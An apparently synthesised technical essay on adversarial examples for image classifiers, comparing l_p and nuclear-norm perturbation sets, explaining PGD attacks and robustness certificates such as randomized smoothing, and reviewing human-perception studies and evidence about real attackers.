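# Adversarial perturbations beyond l_p norms and the certification of defences against them

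## Perturbation sets, matrix norms and robustness certificates

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In image classification, the attacker usually starts with an ordinary picture that the model labels correctly, then alters the pixel values, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the model's label changes. Two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, independently reported the effect in 2013. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper.

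Researchers have since developed training methods that make models harder to fool, and certificates, which guarantee that no change from a stated set alters a model's prediction. Both depend on the stated set, which is nearly always a ball in an l_p norm, a measure of size computed from the individual pixel changes. But an image is also a grid, and an attacker can just as well use a measure that depends on how the grid's rows and columns line up.

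### Attacks as constrained maximisation

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and L(x, y) for the loss, the quantity that training drives down and that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. An attacker who may add any perturbation δ from a set S faces this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

S is the perturbation set. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) calls it the distortion set, and much of the literature describes it as part of the "threat model". If the best δ changes the label, x + δ is an adversarial example. The attacker can instead look for the smallest δ that changes the label, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) covers both this variant and the fixed-budget version. Either way, the attacker needs a measure of how big δ is.

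Most work assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reasons for it: white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately, and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

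The cheapest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step: it moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and repairs the result after each:

new x = P( x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection P replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The sign is used for l_infinity balls; other balls need different steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliable this search is. For several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed ball and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated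 points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. All the restarts in the 2017 experiment took place inside l_infinity balls, so they are evidence about the search but not about whether S was the right set to search.

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current batch of images, then updates the parameters to minimise the loss that the attack tries to maximise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3. Their adversarially trained network scored 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under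 20-step PGD. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is now 74%, achieved with 300 million generated training images.

None of these numbers is a guarantee. Training can only approximate the inner maximum, so the loss it lowers is an underestimate of the worst case.

### Three pixels, three norms

The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) changes a three-pixel image whose brightness values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. All three come from one formula, which raises the absolute changes to the power p, sums them and takes the p-th root. The l_infinity norm is the limit as p goes to infinity.

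A uniform brightening, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), has an l_1 norm of 0.75, an l_2 norm of about 0.43 and an l_infinity norm of 0.25. It is therefore larger than δ in l_1 but smaller in l_2 and l_infinity. An attacker with an l_infinity budget of 0.3 may use the brightening but not δ, while an attacker with an l_1 budget of 0.7 may use δ but not the brightening. The set of all perturbations up to a given size is called a ball, although only the l_2 ball is round. For two pixels, the l_1 ball is a diamond and the l_infinity ball is a square.

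These balls became the standard perturbation sets mostly because they were convenient. Szegedy's group measured perturbations in l_2, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, and l_infinity soon came into use too. Goodfellow explains that the balls let experimenters score a classifier on images outside the dataset without paying people to label every attacked image, which is slow and expensive. If an attacked image stays close enough to a labelled one, the experimenter can give it the same label. On this account, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, and the perturbation need not be invisible.

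Goodfellow also showed that the choice of norm matters. MNIST contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in l_2, while random noise that leaves a 4 perfectly readable has an l_2 norm of 4.8. In l_infinity, the noise is smaller than the distance between different digits, as it should be, with a norm of 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair.

The second attraction is that projection takes little computation, which matters because PGD projects after every step. For l_infinity, projection clips each pixel change to the range from −ε to ε, and for l_2 it scales δ down to length ε if it is longer. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (Combettes and Pokutta, 2021) lists the number of operations for l_1, l_2 and l_infinity as proportional to the number of pixels. Using the same set and radius also makes results comparable, because two groups that report accuracy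 at l_infinity radius 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale) have allowed the same perturbations.

Few of the people who built this convention took it for a model of real attackers. Goodfellow calls norm balls a toy game, and Mądry and colleagues named better notions of perceptual similarity as future work. The usual justification is weaker than a claim of realism. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness in an l_p ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model without l_p robustness is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defences, likewise treats l_p robustness as necessary but not sufficient. This is a good reason to run l_p tests, but not to rely on them alone.

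### One colour channel as a matrix

A greyscale image of m by n pixels is a matrix with one brightness value per entry. A colour image is three such matrices, one each for red, green and blue, and a perturbation of one channel is also a matrix. Kazemi and colleagues include a version of their attack that measures each channel separately and adds up the results.

The simplest non-zero matrix is built from two profiles, one with a number for each row and one with a number for each column, and each cell holds the product of its row's number and its column's number. Stripes and a smooth fade from left to right are examples. Any matrix is a sum of such patterns with perpendicular profiles, and the singular values are the strengths of the patterns. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so a low-rank matrix is a sum of only a few patterns. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed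 Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, mention the textbook use of this for image compression, which keeps the k strongest patterns of an m by n image and stores k(m + n − k) numbers instead of mn. For a 224 by 224 image and k = 20, that is 8,560 numbers instead of 50,176.

Three matrix norms follow from the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of them. The nuclear norm, also called the trace norm or Schatten 1-norm, is their sum. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it equals the l_2 norm of the pixels, so it adds nothing new. Two perturbations of a 2 by 2 image, differing in one sign, show what the other two norms register:

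| Perturbation (row 1; row 2) | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity | Singular values | Rank | Spectral norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.1; 0.1, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.141 and 0.141 | 2 | 0.141 | 0.283 |

The two perturbations have the same l_p norm for every p, because each pixel changes by the same absolute amount in both. A nuclear-norm ball of radius 0.25 contains the flat perturbation and excludes the other. With only four pixels, their nuclear norms differ by a factor of 1.41. On a 32 by 32 grid, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the flattest and most scrambled patterns of equal-sized changes differ by a factor of the square root of 32, about 5.7.

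Recht and colleagues explain the nuclear norm by comparing matrices with vectors. The nuclear norm is the l_1 norm of a matrix's singular values, so it favours matrices with few non-zero singular values, just as the l_1 norm favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A nuclear-norm ball contains small full-rank perturbations as well as low-rank ones, but its extreme points all have rank one. An attack that moves toward these points therefore builds its perturbation from a few rank-one patterns.

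If a model's score is linear in the image, adding a perturbation δ changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each gradient entry times the matching entry of δ. The largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause is called the dual norm of the gradient, and it depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The l_infinity and l_1 norms are dual to each other, as are the spectral and nuclear norms, and the l_2 norm is its own dual.

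A gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Over the unit nuclear-norm ball, the largest change is the spectral norm, 3, and the perturbation with 0.5 in every cell achieves it. Over the unit l_2 ball, the largest change is the square root of 10, about 3.16. Over the unit l_infinity ball, it is 6, since the attacker can move all four pixels by a full unit.

Recht and colleagues prove that the spectral and nuclear norms are dual. Given a matrix X, they set all its non-zero singular values to 1 to get a matrix Y with spectral norm 1. The entry-by-entry product of X and Y sums to the nuclear norm of X, so the dual of the spectral norm, evaluated at X, is at least that large. They then use a bound from semidefinite programming to show that it is no larger.

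### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a guarantee, for one model and one input, that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. When the set is a ball, the certified radius at that input is the radius of the largest ball for which the guarantee has been obtained. For a linear two-class model, the largest radius that can be certified is exactly the winning score's lead divided by the dual norm of the lead's gradient. If the lead is 1.5 and has the gradient above, no perturbation with nuclear norm below 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 can close the gap. In l_infinity the radius is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Because the radius depends on the norm even for the same model and input, it can be interpreted only when the norm is stated.

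A certificate guarantees only that a model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. For this reason, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

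Certified accuracy is easy to confuse with accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after one particular attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose that a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, that PGD finds adversarial examples for 400 of those, and that a certificate covers 300 of the remaining 500. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%, because the other 200 images have neither a known adversarial example nor a certificate. A sharper proof can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can lower the upper bound. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

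The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed both for five networks on 10,000 test images. An adversarially trained network held up well against PGD, but the certificate could confirm little of that apparent robustness. Only a network trained to improve its certificate did well on both. A poor certificate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks robustness, since the proof may be too loose.

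This assumes that both numbers use the same perturbation set. If the certificate covers an l_2 ball and the attack searches a nuclear-norm ball, the two numbers no longer bracket the true value unless one ball contains the other.

The theorems behind certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certified defence. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that radius.

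### Bounds through the network

One of the two main ways to obtain a certificate for a neural network is to analyse the network itself. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) define the task as finding, for each rival class, the smallest margin of the correct class over that rival across all perturbations in the set. If every such minimum is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction. The problem is NP-complete, so exact solutions are infeasible for large networks, and practical methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the minimum.

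Interval arithmetic is the simplest example. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2(0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1. Passing such ranges from layer to layer gives a range for every class score, and the certificate holds if the correct class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest. The ranges are usually too wide, because they allow combinations of values that no single input could produce, and the excess builds up with depth. Tighter methods track some of the relations between units but take more computing time.

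A simpler way to certify a network is to use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the scores never change by more than L times the size of the change in the input. With sizes measured in l_2, a lead of M gives a certified radius of M/(√2 · L). For an ordinary network, however, L is unknown or the available estimate is too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 image for two models. An ordinary network's lead was 10.2 but fell to zero within an l_2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34.

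### Majority votes under random noise

The other approach treats the network as a black box. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel in many copies of the input, and finds the class f returns most often. A new, smoothed classifier predicts that class, and the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f.

Cohen and colleagues proved how far the vote protects the prediction. If the winning class has probability at least p under the noise, with p above one half, the smoothed prediction is constant within the l_2 radius

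R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the function that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R about 0.64.

Shifting the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers f that give the winning class probability p on the original copies, the proof finds the one whose probability for that class falls most after the shift. This worst-case classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and its probability for the winning class after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 norm of δ. That probability stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. In the example, a shift of length 0.3 lowers the worst-case share from 90% to about 75%, which is still a majority.

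Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is wrong. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ at that confidence takes about 100,000 samples. A larger σ raises the limit but obscures the image, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A perturbation of size 1 can change 100 pixel values by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 of them by 8.

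The formula is also tight. For any δ longer than R, some classifier has the same vote on the original image but a different majority after the shift. If only the vote is known, Gaussian smoothing certifies exactly an l_2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that other noise distributions give other shapes. The proof uses only the perturbation's Euclidean length, so a rank-one stripe pattern and a scrambled one of equal length get the same guarantee.

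## Human studies and real attacks as evidence against pixel distance

An l_p certificate protects against an attacker only if its l_p ball resembles the set of changes the attacker could get away with. Researchers have checked this by asking people what they see in altered images and by examining attacks on working systems. The human studies can show that a norm disagrees with perception, but only real attacks can show whether attackers care about perception.

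### Necessary and sufficient closeness

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, consider separately whether closeness in a norm is necessary for similarity and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if every image that looks like the original lies inside the norm ball around the original, and sufficient if every image in that ball looks like the original.

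Small rotations and shifts show that two images can look alike without being close in l_p distance. Sharif and colleagues took two 32 by 32 pictures from earlier work, a dog and a horse, that a network misclassified after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the l_infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, yet a person still sees the same dog. An l_infinity ball large enough to include the rotated dog image would also include a uniform grey square.

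In the test of sufficiency, 399 people in the United States each labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. Separate groups saw the originals, attacks meant to fool only the network, and attacks of about the same size meant to fool people too. For MNIST, a team member made the last set by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, a gradient attack either preserved or damaged the image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. The l_0 "norm" in the table counts changed pixels.

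| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Human accuracy on originals | On attacks meant for the network | On attacks meant for people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Distance alone clearly does not determine what people see, but the perturbation budgets were large. An l_infinity change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, about three times the common 8/255, and an l_2 change of 6 is twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Sharif and colleagues concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. The evidence that a small distance does not guarantee that two images look alike is therefore weak at the radii that certificates usually cover, whereas the turned dog is a problem at any useful radius.

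### The point at which a change becomes visible

People can notice a change to an image long before it alters the label they would give. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice the change. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The experiment used three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and ten kinds of perturbation for each. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed all the attention checks.

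The experiment by Sen and colleagues rules out every l_p norm as a match for human perception. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount are equal in every l_p norm, so if any such norm matched perception, people should notice both at the same amount of change. In the cat image, they changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 brightness steps and those around the eyes at 37.

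Perturbations that cover the whole picture differed even more. On the macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a median l_2 length of about 1,049, on the 0-to-255 scale. The median was 4,402 when the contrast was lowered by moving every value an equal amount toward mid-grey. These lengths correspond to roughly 2 steps per value for the noise and 8 or 9 for the loss of contrast. An attacker who can use coherent changes can therefore make larger changes without being noticed than an l_2 budget set by the visibility of noise would allow.

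Three photographs are enough to refute a claim about all images, but not to rank the alternatives confidently. The rarely used l_3 norm came closest to constant across the just-noticeable images. SSIM failed, as did earth mover's distance (the cost of turning one image's brightness histogram into the other's) and distance between a network's internal features. The last measure failed because PGD is designed to disturb those features. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

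Newer metrics still do not fully match human judgement. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour images or alter them with a generative model, with no l_p limit, against a network adversarially trained at l_infinity radius 4/255. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the matching original. The researchers had decided to treat a difference of up to 0.2 points between real and attacked images as negligible, but the smallest difference they found was 1.1, for an attack that fooled the network on only 8% of images. The attack that fooled it on 92% scored −1.69, compared with 1.03 for real images.

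Participants knew that they were looking for modifications, so the study probably overstates what a casual viewer would notice. Its comparison with automatic metrics is stronger evidence. Even the best of 15 metrics that compare an attacked image with its original rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings. The Fréchet distance, a popular kind of realism score, ranked the attack with the most obvious recolouring first.

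People also disagree among themselves. In the standard similarity test, a person sees a reference patch and two distorted versions and picks the closer one. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that human inconsistency limits a metric's score to 83%. Even a better metric might not make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes this vulnerability to the region that a network assigns to each class, which extends in far more dimensions than the region a person would assign to it.

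### Certified balls that contain other classes

A ball can also be too large. If it contains an image that people would label differently from the one at its centre, a model that gives every image in the ball the same label must mislabel at least one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such images inside the balls used for MNIST.

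For each of 100 test digits, their program found the closest training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit toward that image within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At l_infinity radius 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

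They gave these images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, agreement fell to 12%. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but certified accuracy counts a prediction as right if it matches the label of the unaltered image, and that label no longer applied to many of these images.

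Training for robustness made this failure more common. Among the program's images at radius 0.3 that changed the label people gave, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed with them on none.

Choosing a better distance does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a new image could be classified perfectly by finding the nearest example, so constructing an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With any other distance, a radius large enough to include all harmless changes will, for some images, also include changes of class.

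MNIST is an extreme case, because researchers can certify very large balls on it. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite l_infinity changes of 32/255 that turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The usual bound of 8/255 is smaller than both. The l_2 norm is a poor measure for changes to small objects. A change of length 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, though random noise of that length was imperceptible.

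### What attackers need to hide

These studies all test whether a change is visible or alters the label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask whether an attacker has any reason to keep the change invisible. They sort attackers by what the altered input must achieve and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| Constraint on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
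|---|---|
| No person can tell the input from a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original survives | Pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed |
| The input looks genuine | Disguise that gets past face recognition and a guard |
| The input carries a payload | Spam, malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate an ugly picture, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. The same is true of the literature's favourite example, a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. The published sticker attacks on signs are plainly visible, and anyone who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Stickers fit a different perturbation set, in which the attacker can change one small region completely, and certified defences exist for that set.

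Gilmer and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 0% by altering only background pixels, which left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled it, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the network. Both attacks are far outside the l_p ball for which the network was trained.

The evidence from deployed systems mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports finding no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The researchers also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority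 were unlike anything in its training data, and the others that the researchers examined relied on decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-placed teams used only their knowledge of the field.

Later reports are similar. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that deleting the logo from a fake page defeats detectors that identify the brand by its logo. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had to build software to get past the cloaking that hides phishing pages from automatic inspection. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats that there is no concrete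 evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

One report, Push Security's undated catalogue entry *Visual obfuscation*, points the other way. It says that phishing kits defeat screenshot comparison with a blur overlay or a colour shift too slight for a person to notice. The entry does not say how often this happens, and Push Security, as a security vendor, has an interest in the threat. If the entry is accurate, though, some attackers do want imperceptible changes, and they get them from generic image effects without computing a gradient. A uniform colour shift adds the same number to every pixel of a channel, so the perturbation to that channel is a rank-one matrix.

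Incident records miss attacks that succeed unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues end their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. This would stop holding if gradient attacks came to need few resources or if defenders blocked the easier methods.

An attack that fools a model may still fail against the product built around it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) measured attacks on commercial cars and found that many systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work in frame after frame, because these systems retain the sign after one correct detection. Success rates calculated without accounting for this memory can be wrong by about 50 percentage points.

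### The case for l_p balls as a minimum

Defenders of l_p tests can accept nearly all of this, because their argument does not depend on whether real attackers use tiny pixel changes. An attacker who may use any harmless change may also use the tiny ones in a small l_infinity ball, so a model that fails on those also fails against that attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues object that many l_p defences raise the error rate on ordinary images. An attacker can exploit that by submitting unaltered pictures until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in his own subsection. He argues that security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that one FGSM step finds an error in most undefended models with high probability. His argument seems right for attackers with white-box access, who are rare in the incident reports.

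The containment argument holds only while the ball is small enough to exclude changes of class. Passing a test inside the ball also does not establish robustness to changes outside it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened in l_infinity remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the hope was that a solution to the l_p problem would carry over to other problems, but the best defences have essentially optimised the l_p score directly and do not seem to generalise.

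### Conditions for a better perturbation set

A useful perturbation set should preserve the label. No practical distance does this perfectly, so people should check the radius by judging images at the edge of the ball as well as typical ones. The set should also contain changes that an attacker or a bad camera might plausibly produce. Whether these changes must be invisible depends on the attacker. For example, a phishing page has to look genuine to its victim, but a pirated stream only has to be watchable.

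The remaining condition is mathematical: an attacker or a tester must be able to search the set for its worst member, and a certificate must bound how much any member can change the model's scores. The l_p balls meet this condition easily, but the attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested meet it poorly, because "looks real to people" does not define a set precisely enough to use in a proof.

Nuclear-norm balls may meet all of these conditions. They are convex, and their dual norm is known. In *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022) argue that perturbations from these balls resemble blur, so a viewer may notice them but take them for an ordinary flaw in the picture. SSIM, which researchers have used to score low-rank attacks, is a poor substitute for asking viewers whether this is true. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, pictures of two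 different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, while the first picture and a noisy copy of it score 0.77.

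## What the mathematics of norm balls settles

A nuclear-norm attack can get past a valid l_2 certificate of radius 0.5 only with a perturbation whose l_2 norm exceeds 0.5. The geometry of a given nuclear-norm ball determines whether it contains such perturbations.

Standard inequalities translate between l_p norms and the nuclear norm with computable constants, although Kazemi and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that nuclear-norm attacks may defeat l_p certificates "given the lack of explicit mathematical translation across norms". An l_2 certificate carries over to the nuclear norm at its full radius, while l_1 certificates, and l_infinity certificates of the usual size, cover very little.

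### Five norms in order

For any perturbation of a single channel,

largest entry ≤ spectral norm ≤ l_2 norm ≤ nuclear norm ≤ l_1 norm,

where the largest entry is the l_infinity norm.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere gives one column of the matrix, and a column is at least as long as its largest entry. This proves the first inequality.

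The next two inequalities compare functions of the same singular values. The largest value is at most the square root of the sum of squares, which is at most the plain sum, because squaring the sum gives the same squares plus nonnegative cross terms. With singular values 3 and 1, for example, the three norms are 3, about 3.16 and 4.

The last inequality follows from treating the perturbation as a sum of single-pixel changes. Each change is a matrix with one non-zero entry, so its only non-zero singular value is the absolute value of that entry. By the triangle inequality, the nuclear norm of the perturbation is at most the sum of the nuclear norms of these changes, which equals the perturbation's l_1 norm.

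There is also a limit on how far the nuclear norm can exceed the l_2 norm:

nuclear norm ≤ √rank × l_2 norm.

*Guaranteed Minimum Rank Approximation from Linear Observations by Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2009) derives this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum of r numbers is at most √r times the square root of the sum of their squares, and it reaches this maximum when the numbers are all equal. For a rank-one perturbation, the nuclear and l_2 norms are equal. On a 32 by 32 channel, the nuclear norm is at most √32, or about 5.7, times the l_2 norm.

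### Which certificates carry over

If a perturbation has nuclear norm at most R, its l_2 and l_infinity norms are also at most R. An l_2 or l_infinity certificate of radius R therefore covers the whole nuclear-norm ball of radius R. It doesn't cover any larger nuclear-norm ball, because changing a single pixel by slightly more than R makes all three norms slightly more than R.

The l_1 norm is never smaller than the nuclear norm, so an l_1 certificate covers much less. The l_1 norm of a rank-one pattern is the l_1 norm of its row profile times that of its column profile. For an m by n channel and a pattern of nuclear norm 1, this product can be as large as √(mn), the square root of the number of pixels, and a flat change reaches that value. So an l_1 certificate of radius R covers nuclear-norm balls only up to radius R/√(mn).

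The table gives these conversions for one 32 by 32 channel, along with those for a certificate that starts from the nuclear norm.

| l_p norm | Nuclear radius covered by an l_p certificate of radius 1 | l_p radius covered by a nuclear-norm certificate of radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.031 | 1 |
| l_2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| l_infinity | 1 | 0.0055 |

Researchers convert certificates between l_p norms in this way, though the resulting guarantees are often weak. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) turns l_2 certificates from randomized smoothing into l_infinity certificates by dividing the radius by the square root of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so covering an l_infinity radius of 8/255 takes an l_2 radius of 1.739. The paper cites a smoothed classifier with 24% certified accuracy at about that radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural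 Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) and *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l_infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) use the same conversion. Converting to the nuclear norm requires no division. On a single channel, an l_2 certificate of radius 1.739 covers the nuclear-norm ball of the same radius.

Kazemi and colleagues worded their warning more carefully in the 2020 version of their paper. They acknowledged that all norms on images are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times any other, but cautioned that a guarantee "may become shallow" in a different norm. Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) also note in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* that the constants vary.

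That warning does apply to l_infinity certificates, even though their constant is 1, because their radii are small. A certificate at 8/255 covers only perturbations with a nuclear norm of at most 0.031, and nuclear-norm attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have a radius of 1 or more. l_2 certificates for the same images often have radii of 0.25 to 1, so they cover a useful part of the range.

It also follows that low rank by itself does not help an attacker against an l_2 certificate. Savostianova and colleagues' attack, LoRa-PGD, searches for perturbations of a chosen rank, and in one set of experiments they fix the perturbations' l_2 norm. Those perturbations are all in the l_2 ball of that radius, so a certificate for the ball already covers them.

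### Nuclear norm 1 on a 32 by 32 channel

The first three perturbations in this table have nuclear norm 1. The fourth has about the same largest pixel change as the second and third but a much larger nuclear norm.

| Change to the channel | Rank | l_infinity | Spectral | l_2 | Nuclear | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel rises by 1/32 | 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
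| The 32 diagonal pixels rise by 1/32 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves 8/255 up or down at random | 32 | 0.031 | about 0.34 | 1.00 | about 4.8 | 32.1 |

The single-pixel change is far outside the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255. The flat change is just inside it, since 1/32 is 0.03125 and 8/255 is 0.03137. The diagonal change is a multiple of the identity matrix, so its 32 singular values are equal and its l_2 norm is as small as the rank inequality allows.

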